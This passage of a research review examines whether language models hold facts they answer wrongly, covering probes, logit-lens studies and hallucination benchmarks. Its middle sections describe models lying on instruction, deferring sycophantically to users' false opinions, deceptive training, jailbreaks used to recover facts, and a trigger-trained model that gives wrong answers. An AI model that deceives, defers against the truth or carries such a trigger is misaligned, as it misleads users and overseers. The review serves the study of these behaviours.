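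The model might instead infer the answer from related facts, such as that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. Calderon and colleagues consider this less likely than recall, because the facts don't require inference and because thinking rarely helps with facts the model hasn't encoded. They acknowledge that inference could also partly explain the second point, since a model that lacks a fact may lack the related facts too. They favour the explanation that writing about the band's early days gives the model text closer to the passage in which it learned the fact.

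### Errors on questions the model has just answered

A stricter test of whether a model holds a fact requires it to give the right answer every time. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, asked a model each question six times after three worked examples. They counted the fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if all six were wrong. They left out the remaining questions, which were only about 5% of the total.

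They then asked the known questions again with extra text in front. The mildest version told the model to be accurate. Others imitated a chatty user, or described a weak student called Bob taking a test, with spelling mistakes. The harshest placed three questions with false answers before the real question. The models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and the questions came from two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

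The models now got 4% to 24% of the known questions wrong. In some cases, even an instruction to be accurate was enough to cause an error. Llama correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal in the plain setting, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for factual answers.

These percentages are shares of known questions, so to find what share of errors concern known facts, we also need the number of unknown questions. With the chatty prompt, Llama missed 767 known TriviaQA questions, and 7,356 questions were unknown. If it got all the unknown ones wrong too, known facts account for 767 / 8,123, or 9%, of its errors. The same calculation gives 5% to 11% across the three models and two collections, and 7% to 27% with the false examples.

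Some of these errors may not be real, because the researchers marked an answer wrong if the expected words didn't appear in its first five tokens. A correct but long-winded answer could fail this test, and a chatty prompt makes such answers more likely. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) repeated the procedure with a ten-token limit and filtered out synonyms, near matches and non-answers. The filter removed 10% to 45% of the errors, but it was deliberately strict and may have removed some real ones.

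The later study tested whether the remaining errors were just near misses. It measured the model's certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, that token's lead over the second most likely one, and how much the meaning varied across repeated answers. Each measure had a cut-off, chosen to best separate right answers from wrong ones. In between 10% and 40% of the errors on known facts, the model's certainty was above the cut-off.

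The confident errors also recur across prompts. The researchers compared a prompt written in the voice of a schoolchild with the one about Bob, and divided the number of confident errors that occurred under both by the number under either. When confidence was measured by first-token probability, the overlap was 18% to 36%, compared with 3% to 13% for randomly chosen errors. So at least some of these errors result from something about the question, not from accidents of sampling.

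A confident error on a known fact doesn't show that the model overrode a correct internal answer. The certainty scores come from the output, and a model can be certain of "Arctic fox" because the new prompt led it directly to that answer, without "polar bear" having been ahead at any earlier layer.

### One right answer among many rewordings

The opposite approach counts a fact as accessible if the model ever gets it right. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues took questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and tried up to 30 rewordings of each, with different instructions and sampling settings. They called the original error a semantic illusion if any attempt produced the right answer, and a confabulation if none did and the model never expressed doubt.

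The first term comes from psychology. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", even though they know it was Noah.

By this test, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% involved expressed uncertainty. When an added instruction allowed the model to say it didn't know, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, while semantic illusions stayed at about the same level. So for most of the errors that no rewording could fix, the model would admit ignorance at least once if allowed to, as one would expect if it lacked the fact.

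One correct answer in 30 attempts is weak evidence that the model stored the fact, however. If a model has not stored the answer but has a 5% chance of guessing it each time, its chance of at least one success in 30 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. For the typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of the variants correctly and Llama 13%, or about five and four rewordings out of 30.

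Kim and colleagues checked that the rewordings didn't make the right answer more likely on average, which rules out accidental hints but not lucky guesses. They also found that the labels stabilise after about ten rewordings. If lucky guesses alone explained the correct answers, further rewordings should keep changing labels from confabulation to semantic illusion, at least until the guessable questions ran out.

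The distinction predicts which errors are easy to fix. Methods based on the model's uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions and 4% of the confabulations that they flagged. Simhi and colleagues found a similar gap in 2024, when adding an instruction to be factual fixed 9% to 51% of errors on known facts and 1% to 3% of errors on unknown ones. Part of the gap follows from how the errors are classified, since almost any second attempt has a chance on a question the model sometimes gets right.

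The three approaches give very different answers to the question of how many errors concern stored facts:

| Study | Models | Test for holding the fact | Share of errors or unknown facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simhi and colleagues | Three models, 7B to 9B | Six correct answers out of six | 5–11% with a chatty prompt, 7–27% after false examples |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B | One correct answer under any variant | 62% |
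| Calderon and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B | Mostly correct on one of two tests with the source passage | 53% |
| Calderon and colleagues | GPT-5 | The same | 88% |

The last two rows cover facts that the model doesn't know without thinking. Differences between the tests explain much of the spread, though the questions also differ between studies. If a model always gets a question wrong in its plain form but gets it right in 4 of 30 rewordings, it counts as lacking the fact under the first test and as having access to it under the second. The low figures in the first row therefore show that few errors concern facts the model can state reliably. Small models may still have stored many of the facts they get wrong.

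### Answers a model recognises but doesn't produce

All of these tests require the model to give the right answer at least once. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked instead for knowledge that never reaches the output. They asked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. If the correct answer wasn't in the sample, they added it by hand.

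They then gave every answer several scores. Some used only the model's outputs, such as the probability that the model would generate the answer, or that it would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe that read the model's hidden state after the question and answer. For each score, they took pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher.

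One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table shows the candidates for Gemma.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probe score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
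| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers can be paired in eight ways. The generation probabilities rank the correct answer higher in three of these pairs, and the probe does so in all eight. Despite this perfect ranking, the probe gives even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being right.

Across all the questions, the probe's measure of knowledge was on average 40% higher than the best output-based measure (for example, 0.7 rather than 0.5). The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

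For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the correct answer to these samples, the probe sometimes ranked it above every wrong one. Under their strictest conditions, this happened for 7.2% of all questions, or about one in eight of those without a correct sample.

The finding is more surprising when the right answer has more competitors. A random score would rank it first a fifth of the time against four wrong answers, as in the Volvo example, but only about 1% of the time against a hundred. The finding is also more convincing because the probe learned from correct answers that the model itself had preferred, so one would expect it to be biased against an answer the model never gives.

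Gekhman and colleagues describe these as answers that the model knows perfectly but can't generate. However, as in Marín's forced runs, the probe reads the hidden state when "Volvo Buses" is already in the input. The model may connect "Volvo Buses" with the B58 when both are in the input, without ever retrieving "Volvo Buses" from the B58 alone. That would be a failure of recall, much like the failure on reversed questions that models can answer only in multiple choice.

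### Stored, but perhaps never reached

A correct completion of the Oasis passage is good evidence that the model has stored the fact. It doesn't show whether a wrong answer to the question alone came from failing to recall the fact or from suppressing it late in the computation.

Letting the model think before it answers doesn't separate the two possibilities either. Writing some text about Manchester clubs might bring out "Oasis" where the bare question never did, or it might change what the late layers do if they had been suppressing "Oasis". A thousand samples without a correct answer are equally ambiguous, since the answer's final probability is close to zero whether it never rose or rose in earlier layers and then fell.

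These tests put a rough upper limit on the share of errors that late suppression can explain, because a model can only suppress a fact it has stored. On WikiProfile, Gemma 3 1B encodes 14% of the facts it doesn't directly know, Gemma 3 4B encodes 36% and GPT-5 encodes 88%. The lopsided definitions probably make these figures too high, though any stored facts that both tests miss would lower them.

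The ceiling is therefore lowest for models of the size that most layer-by-layer studies use, and highest for commercial models whose layers outsiders can't examine. A more informative experiment would profile a large model with public weights, identify the facts it encodes but gets wrong, and examine its layers on the prompts it failed on.

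## When models do turn away from an answer they hold

Researchers can take questions that a model answers correctly and add something to the prompt that favors a wrong answer, such as an instruction to lie, a user's mistaken opinion or a set of false examples. If the model changes its answer, it is turning away from an answer it holds, and researchers can study what happens inside the network when it does so. They can then check whether the same thing happens in ordinary hallucinations.

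### Lying on instruction

Lying seems to depend on a small part of the network. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, researchers told the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 to lie, and used three different methods to identify the same five layers as important. They then got the model to answer honestly by intervening on just 46 attention heads, less than 1% of the total.

Interventions can also make a lying model truthful again. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) cites a result from *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) in which intervening on 12 of a model's 1,024 heads was enough to reduce lying to the model's usual hallucination rate. So lying meets the last of the four conditions for turning away, which is that undoing the responsible computation brings the answer back. The remaining hallucinations apparently have some other cause.

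In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) traced lies through a model's layers. Their main results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They asked the model whether statements such as "Antananarivo is a name of a country" are true, first under a plain prompt and then under 156 prompts that told it to lie. Antananarivo is a city, so the honest answer is "False" and the lie is "True".

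For each prompt and layer, they averaged the hidden states for the true statements, did the same for the false ones, and subtracted:

f = (average state for true statements) − (average state for false statements)

They call f the factuality direction. At each layer l, they then compared the direction under the honest prompt with the one under a lying prompt:

c(l) = cos(f_honest, f_lying)

Suppose a hidden state has just two numbers. Under the honest prompt, true statements average (2, 0) and false ones (−2, 0), so f is (4, 0). Under the lying prompt, true statements average (−2, 5) and false ones (2, 5), so f is (−4, 0), and the cosine between the two values of f is −1. The instruction to lie also adds 5 to the second number of every state, but the subtraction removes that shift.

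In Llama, the two directions are roughly parallel when true and false statements first form separate groups. From about layer 9, the angle between them grows until they are nearly opposite. *Interpretability of LLM Deception* had earlier described three stages of deception in 20 chat models. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found a few individual features that change sign when the model is told to deceive, but didn't test whether they affect the answer.

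Some of this reversal was bound to happen, because Yang and colleagues kept only the trials in which the model followed its instructions. In those trials, the model answers a true statement with "True" under the honest prompt and "False" under the lying one. The two directions must therefore favour opposite words by the last layer, at the position where the model picks its answer.

In the earlier layers, a linear classifier can separate true from false statements under either prompt, and the directions for the two prompts still roughly agree. We wouldn't expect that agreement if the model had worked with reversed labels from the start. The model seems to represent whether the statement is true before it prepares the opposite answer.

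Yang and colleagues average over many statements, append no answer, and compare the same true-false difference under two prompts. In their measure, a cosine near −1 means that true and false statements have swapped sides. Marín instead measured the angle between the displacement vectors for two forced answers, which doesn't indicate such a swap.

### The same rotation in other tasks

The factuality direction also reverses when the system prompt tells the model to agree with the user and the user states a wrong opinion. Researchers call this kind of deference sycophancy.

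Yang and colleagues then tried a task unrelated to truth. Alice and Bob sit facing each other, with a plant on Alice's left, and the model has to say which side the plant is on from Bob's point of view. The researchers computed a left-right direction in the same way as the factuality direction, and it rotated about as far as the factuality direction does when the model lies. The model answers this task correctly, so this kind of rotation isn't a sign of error. It may occur whenever a model has to work out one thing and report its opposite.

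The factuality direction also rotates between honest and deceptive conditions when the prompt doesn't explicitly tell the model to lie. In one such prompt, the model plays a Volkswagen salesman, and when a customer asks whether the company's rigged emissions test was an accident, the model says it was.

Yang and colleagues looked for causes by patching attention heads, which meant replacing the output of selected heads in honest runs with those heads' average output from lying runs. Most heads had little effect alone, but a few in layers 13 to 15 had a large effect. Patching the strongest heads together produced most of the shift towards lying, and the factuality direction rotated too. Patching the same number of random heads did almost nothing.

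The paper concludes that the behaviour and the rotation have a common cause. It doesn't claim that the rotation causes the lie, and the experiment couldn't show that, because it never changes only the direction. Some link between the two was inevitable, since a patch that reverses the model's answers must reverse the direction at the point where the model picks them.

### Whether hallucinations rotate

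Yang and colleagues used hallucination as the negative control, a case in which they expected no rotation. They asked each true/false question ten times under ordinary prompts, such as an instruction to be helpful and honest. They counted a fact as known if the model was right at least eight times, and as unknown if it was wrong at least eight times, in which case they counted the answers as hallucinations. They then compared the factuality directions for the unknown and known statements.

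For hallucinated answers, true and false statements were harder to separate, and in later layers their states formed curves instead of two groups on either side of a line. One direction doesn't describe a curve well, so the cosine is less meaningful here. The cosine showed no consistent move from aligned to opposite across the 20 prompts. Yang and colleagues suggest that a lying model transforms a stable representation of the truth, which a hallucinating model lacks.

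Their summary figures separate the cases less clearly. For each prompt, they measured the largest drop in cosine from any layer in the first half of the network to any layer in the second half. The largest possible drop is 2, from 1 to −1. They also shuffled the true and false labels 10,000 times to see how often a drop as large would occur by chance.

| Case | Prompts | Average drop in cosine | p-value |
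| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying | 148 | 1.45 | below 0.0001 |
| Spatial perspective | 20 | 1.40 | below 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | 97 | 1.16 | 0.63 |
| Told to lie but answered truthfully | 6 | 1.03 | not given |
| Hallucination | 20 | 0.88 | 0.0003 |

Hallucination has the smallest drop, but it isn't close to zero. It is statistically significant, unlike the drop for sycophancy, which the paper treats as a clear case of rotation. The drop is also about 1 for the few prompts where the model disobeyed and told the truth. The evidence for a difference is therefore mostly the weaker separation and the shape of the states.

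The drop of 0.88 isn't evidence that hallucinating models turn away from the truth, either. It is the largest of 256 differences between layers, so even a cosine that varied at random would give a positive number. The model also got the unknown statements wrong, so its late layers had to favour "False" for the true ones and "True" for the false ones. That pushes the cosine below zero whether or not the model ever represented the truth. A cosine that started at 0.2 and ended at −0.68 would give the same drop with little early agreement.

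Unlike the lying comparison, which uses the same statements under two prompts, the hallucination comparison uses different statements. The known and unknown statements may differ in topic or wording, and this alone could make their factuality directions differ.

### Which errors the control leaves out

The bigger problem is how the control selects hallucinations. A model that guessed afresh each time would have about a 5% chance (56/1,024) of being wrong at least eight times out of ten, so the unknown set consists mainly of errors the model makes consistently. Some may come from false claims the model learned, and others from a habit such as answering "True" to anything unfamiliar. In either case, the model probably lacks the fact.

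The selection excludes the errors that matter most for the turning-away account. If a model reliably gives the right answer under an ordinary prompt but the wrong one after a harmless change of context, the fact counts as known and the wrong answer is left out of the analysis. The set may still contain facts that the model could state under a different wording, since Yang and colleagues didn't test for that.

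Averaging would hide these cases. Suppose a tenth of the unknown statements concern facts the model holds, roughly the share that Simhi and colleagues' results imply for models of this size under a chatty prompt. If the true and false statements among them lie at +1 and −1 along the factuality direction, and the others lie at 0, the two group averages are only 0.2 apart instead of 2. The separation would look weak even if the model represented the truth well in a tenth of its errors.

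A better control would take statements that the model always judges correctly and look for prompts that make it err on them without an instruction or opinion that favours the wrong answer. If the factuality direction for those errors began parallel to the honest one and ended opposite to it, hallucination on known facts would resemble lying.

A direct comparison of deception and hallucination has a similar weakness. In *Disentangling Deception and Hallucination Failures in LLMs*, Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give false or evasive answers to some questions it had previously answered correctly, and called these answers deception. For hallucinations, they used questions the original model had got wrong, and assumed it did not know the answers.

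To check that training hadn't erased the facts behind the deceptive answers, the researchers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's trained behaviour. These recovered the correct answer in about 75% of cases, and the researchers kept only those cases. A classifier then told deception from hallucination with 81% accuracy. The researchers also tried steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's hidden states, or turning those states in a chosen direction, as the model runs. Steering switched about 30% to 50% of answers between correct and deceptive but had no comparable effect on hallucinations.

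In the four-way version of the test, however, the classifier labelled 44.5% of the correct answers as deceptive. It seems to detect mainly whether the model has the fact, and much less whether the model expresses it. If the model has the fact but makes an ordinary error, the classifier might therefore label the answer as deceptive or correct.

*Rift* (2026) compares two models that give the same wrong answers. One learns both the correct answers and a trigger that makes it give the wrong ones, while the other learns only the wrong answers. Any internal difference between them therefore can't come from the answer being wrong. This is a useful control for detecting lies, but both models give wrong answers because someone trained them to, so neither is an example of spontaneous error.

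### False examples and the heads that copy them

In text-only models, the best evidence for late suppression comes from prompts that contain false examples. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 11 models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task before asking about a new item. In a toy version, the model sorts words into vegetables, sports and animals. The false examples shift the labels consistently, so "tomato" and "garlic" might both be labelled "sport" before the model has to classify "beet".

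Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to read the model's preferred label at every layer. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same after true and false examples. At a certain depth, between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged sharply, and from there accuracy kept rising after true examples but fell after false ones. The table gives average accuracy on 14 datasets, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

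| Model | False examples, full model | False examples, late layers off | True examples, full model | True examples, late layers off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

GPT-J comes close to meeting all the conditions for turning away. The right label leads more often in the middle of the network than at the end, and disabling the late layers restores some correct answers. Disabling them lowers accuracy only slightly after true examples, so those layers aren't simply correcting poor early guesses. However, it recovers only 10.3 of the 28.1 points lost to false examples. In GPT-NeoX, the gain is smaller than the standard error. Llama 2 7B shows the pattern more consistently, since its predictions at layer 19 are more accurate than its final ones on all 14 datasets.

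One objection is that the model may just be following the examples, having learned that "sport" now means a vegetable. Halawi and colleagues tested this on film reviews by replacing the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with the letters A and B. After false examples, intermediate layers did better than chance with the original labels but not with the letters. The model was therefore using the ordinary meanings of "Positive" and "Negative" and hadn't just learned a new code.

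Attention in the late layers causes most of the accuracy loss after false examples. Switching off only the late attention heads in GPT-J gives 47.6% accuracy after false examples, almost the same as switching off the late layers, while switching off only the late MLPs gives 38.0%. The researchers then found five heads that attend to the labels of similar earlier examples, such as the label after "tomato" when the new word is "beet". Disabling these five, about 1% of the heads, closed on average 38.9% of the gap between accuracy after true examples and accuracy after false ones.

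These heads raise the false label's score by 6.5 more than the correct label's, compared with about zero for random heads. That difference doesn't show that they lower the correct label's score at all. They may only raise the false label's score, by copying a wrong answer that appears many times in the prompt. A plain factual question has no repeated wrong answer for them to copy. The late reduction that Jiang and colleagues found in ordinary factual errors came from MLPs, so it probably has a different mechanism.

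### Opinions that get in before the answer

Sycophancy can also look like a late layer overriding a correct answer. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) put a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", before multiple-choice questions. Seven models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. This figure includes questions the models would have got wrong anyway.

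The readings from Llama 3.1 8B don't quite fit the paper's title. When the user gives no opinion, the logit lens shows a growing preference for the correct answer from about layer 16. When the user gives a wrong opinion, the model never develops a strong preference for the correct answer, and the user's choice takes the lead around layer 19. Wang and colleagues note that the opinion prevents the preference from forming. Later layers therefore have no leading answer to suppress at the position where the model answers.

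Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, worked out the order of events using only questions that a model answered correctly on its own but wrongly after a user's opinion. They copied the hidden state at the last position from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, this began to restore the correct answer from around layer 12.

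For comparison, the researchers made the model choose a different letter without putting an opinion in the prompt, by swapping the letters of two options. Patching between those runs had almost no effect before layer 17. So the model picks its answer from layer 17 onwards, while the opinion is already present several layers earlier.

A small group of early attention heads carries the user's opinion. The phrasing matters little, since eight of the ten most influential heads are the same whether the user gives hydrogen's option letter or describes it as "the lightest and most abundant element". Later heads, which normally fetch the correct option, then fetch the user's option instead.

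Persuasive text has a similar effect. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, placed a misleading passage before multiple-choice questions that four models could otherwise answer. They traced the errors to a few heads in the middle layers that copy whichever option they attend to. In Llama 3, restoring only where the most important head attends, without changing the content it copies, raised the probability of the correct option by 42 percentage points, compared with 47 for restoring the head's entire output. The passage changes which option the head copies, so again the model can err without first reaching the correct answer.

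This appears to conflict with the rotation that Yang and colleagues found in sycophancy, where true and false statements do separate before the direction reverses. But their classifier can detect a representation of truth that the logit lens can't decode as an answer. A model may represent a statement as false without "False" ever becoming its most likely reply. Yang and colleagues' prompts also order the model to agree, while the prompts used by Wang and Chen and their colleagues only state an opinion.

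When the user disagrees vaguely, saying only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", just four of the ten most influential early heads are the same as for a stated opinion. Chen and colleagues found that several of the others encode the model's original correct answer, and patching suggests that they suppress it. But the model has already written that answer in its first reply, so the heads could be working from the text of the conversation without recalling the fact again.

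### What happens to ordinary errors

If the same heads also caused ordinary hallucinations, disabling them should make a model more accurate when nobody is pressuring it. Several of the studies report both results.

| Study and model | Intervention | Result under pressure | Result without pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halawi and colleagues, GPT-J | Late attention heads off | Accuracy 37.4% → 47.6% | Accuracy 65.5% → 64.5% |
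| Sun and colleagues, four models | Small correction to the copying heads | Accuracy up 12 to 41 points | 95% to 96% of decisions unchanged |
| Pandey, Gemma 2 2B | Shared heads off | Agreement with false beliefs 28% → 81% | Accuracy 69% → 70% |

Chen and colleagues similarly report that disabling the opinion heads removes most of the agreement and barely affects plain accuracy. But they had kept only questions that the models answered correctly without an opinion, so plain accuracy could only fall. Sun and colleagues also measured how often decisions stayed the same on questions the models had got right. These results show that the interventions are fairly safe, but not whether they would fix ordinary errors.

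Pandey found that across 12 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, the attention heads that respond most strongly to false statements overlap heavily with those that respond to a user's false belief. In Gemma 2 2B, 13 of the top 15 are the same. Silencing the shared heads makes the model agree with the user more, not less, so these heads seem to reduce agreement.

Pandey concludes that sycophantic models detect the user's error and agree anyway. That conclusion rests on comparing prompts that contain wrong opinions with prompts that contain correct ones, without separating the cases where the model agreed with a wrong opinion from those where it disagreed. The error signal could be strong when the model disagrees and weak when it agrees. Chen and colleagues also suspect that these attention heads track truth rather than the user's opinion.

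Pandey reports that silencing the heads left Qwen3-8B's accuracy unchanged at 50%, but if the test is a choice between true and false, as the description suggests, the model was already guessing. Gemma's 69% is more informative because it indicates that the model can judge isolated statements without these heads. It provides no evidence that the heads were causing the model's remaining errors.

The most useful test is in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026), because it measured accuracy before and after a challenge and included answers that were wrong at first. The researchers asked two small models questions from TruthfulQA, then expressed doubt about each answer. Steering a few middle-layer attention heads away from sycophancy raised accuracy after the challenge from 42.6% to 53.6% in Gemma 3 4B and from 37.2% to 49.3% in Llama 3.2 3B.

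The accuracy of first answers hardly changed, going from 52.4% to 54.8% in Gemma and from 51.8% to 51.2% in Llama. Steering in random directions changed it by similar amounts. Nearly half of the first answers were wrong, so there was room for improvement. Instructing the models to stay truthful raised first-answer accuracy to 62.8% in Gemma and 58.5% in Llama, which suggests that they could have answered some of those questions correctly. The heads that make a model abandon a correct answer under pressure don't appear to be what kept it from giving a correct answer at first.

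## Classifiers that predict errors from hidden states

Even when nobody is pressing a model to change its answer, a probe on its hidden states can often tell its wrong answers from its right ones. It is tempting to conclude that the model knew the truth all along. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A probe can predict from a hidden state that the model's answer is wrong.
2. The hidden state therefore contains information about whether the answer is wrong.
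3. It can contain that information only if it also contains the correct answer.
4. The model therefore had the correct answer and gave a different one.

The second step is fair if the probe works on questions outside its training data, but the third doesn't follow. Suppose a model answers "Blur" to the Boardwalk question. Its hidden state might link Blur with London and the Boardwalk with Manchester, which makes "Blur" doubtful but doesn't identify Oasis. Or it might give a little support to each of ten British bands, so any answer would probably be wrong. A probe could flag the error in both cases, but the model holds the correct answer only if its hidden state singles out "Oasis".

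Flagging an error also takes far less information than naming the answer. A yes-or-no flag is one bit, while picking one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits. The difference disappears on true-or-false questions, where rejecting "True" leaves only "False", so results from such questions don't apply to open-ended ones.

### Early evidence for an internal error signal

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, gave two models with about 7 billion weights true and false statements on six topics, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained a small neural network on the hidden states for five topics and tested it on the sixth. It averaged 71% to 83% accuracy, depending on the model.

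Azaria and Mitchell titled their paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying", but they point out that a model can generate a statement and then recognise it as false. This can happen in two ways, neither of which requires a late layer to suppress the correct answer. First, a model writes one token at a time, so its earlier words can rule out the correct answer. Tiztoutine is a town in Morocco, but once a model has written that it is in "the republic of", it can't correctly continue with "Morocco", which is a kingdom, and may write "Niger". Second, a correct answer can have several wordings that split its probability. If three correct wordings have a probability of 20% each and one wrong answer has 40%, the wrong answer is the most likely single output, even though the correct wordings total 60%.

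Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested probes on free-form answers from four models. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Orgad and colleagues' probes worked best at the words that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On TriviaQA, these probes reached 0.85 for a Mistral model and 0.83 for a Llama 3 model, compared with 0.75 and 0.79 for the best measure based on output probabilities. But probes at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, reached 0.76 and 0.77. Orgad and colleagues suggest that this early signal reflects the model's general ability to answer the question. Much of the probes' performance may therefore come from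 recognising hard questions rather than from comparing the given answer with the correct one.

They also sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions on which the model was usually wrong or gave many different answers. They concluded that a model can encode the correct answer while repeatedly generating a wrong one.

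This is better evidence than an error flag because the probe selects an answer. However, the model had to produce that answer in at least one of the 30 samples. The model may also have only recognised an answer already in its input, as in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment.

### Uncertainty is often enough

A detector can do well without any information about which answer is right. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *TriLens*, applied the logit lens at every layer to the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, and kept only the entropy of each reading:

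H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each token in the vocabulary. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. If "Oasis" has probability 0.6 and "Blur" has 0.4, the entropy is 0.67, and swapping the two probabilities does not change it.

For each answer, the detector receives 84 to 126 of these numbers but no token names. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion weights and four datasets, its AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.94. It beat Azaria and Mitchell's method, which uses the hidden states themselves, in 11 of the 12 model-dataset combinations.

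The models in this test read finished answers instead of writing them, and ChatGPT wrote the false answers in one of the datasets, HaluEval. The scores may therefore partly measure how much a model is disrupted by text it wouldn't have written. Entropy also doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. The TriLens paper suggests that entropy may rise when MLPs recall the true answer while the text already contains a wrong one, but it would also rise if the model didn't know the answer.

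Orgad and colleagues' results on the models' own answers also suggest that uncertainty matters. They trained probes to recognise different patterns of error across the 30 samples. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions on which a model gave more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for those on which it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Every sample starts from the same hidden state at the end of the question, so if late layers strongly suppressed the correct answer, the model would make the second, stable kind of error, which the probes identify least well.

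Some probe predictions depend little on the question. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 12 models and then blocked attention from the key words of each question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital". The prediction flipped for some answers but not for others. In those cases where it didn't flip, it also remained largely stable when the researchers removed the question and gave the model only its own answer.

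The second group had lower accuracy and more often concerned obscure people and things. If the hidden state contains no trace of the question, a prediction based on it can't come from knowledge of the correct answer. But the answer itself may contain traces of the question. The example answer about South Carolina's capital mentions the South Carolina State House, so a model could partly reconstruct the question from it.

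### Errors that resemble correct recall

The errors that are hardest to detect tend to concern well-known subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden states mainly show whether a model is drawing on stored associations, whether or not its answer is true. A model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago might use that association to say, wrongly, that he was born there, but the same association would give the correct answer if the question were where he taught law. (The paper's own example of a correct answer is that Obama studied in Chicago, but he studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.) If the model has stored nothing about a person, it may name a plausible city.

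The experiment tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. To sort the errors, the researchers blocked attention from the person's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. They called an error an associated hallucination if the change exceeded the average for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise.

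Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. Associated hallucinations were 16% of all its errors, but roughly 29% of its errors about the most popular people. The table shows how well different signals separate each kind of error from correct answers.

| Signal in Llama 3 8B | AUROC, associated errors | AUROC, unassociated errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
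| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the person's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Mistral's last-token scores are similar, at 0.63 and 0.92. The last row of the table shows that page views alone, a measure of a person's popularity that comes from outside the model, detect unassociated errors almost as well as the hidden state does.

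The geometry of the hidden states fits this. At layer 25 of Llama's 32, the last-token states for different correct answers have an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 with one another. The average is also about 0.2 among associated errors, but it is about 0.5 among unassociated errors. The states for unassociated errors seem to contain little about the person and mostly what the prompts have in common.

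Cheang and colleagues then trained Llama to decline questions that had led to unassociated errors while keeping its correct answers. It declined 82% of new questions of this kind. It also declined 28% of questions that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined of those it had answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

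Part of the similarity follows from the sorting rule, which selects errors that depend heavily on attention to the name. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this and rely more on their interventions at other points in the network. An AUROC of 0.69 also means some difference remains. The probes seem to read the end of the prompt, before the answer, so a probe on the answer itself might do better.

The study didn't test whether the model had stored the correct answers to the questions it got wrong. But models are more likely to have stored facts about popular people, and associated errors are common on those subjects. If a probe confidently flags an error, the model is more likely to have little information about the subject than to have had the right answer and rejected it.

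### When a model checks its own answer

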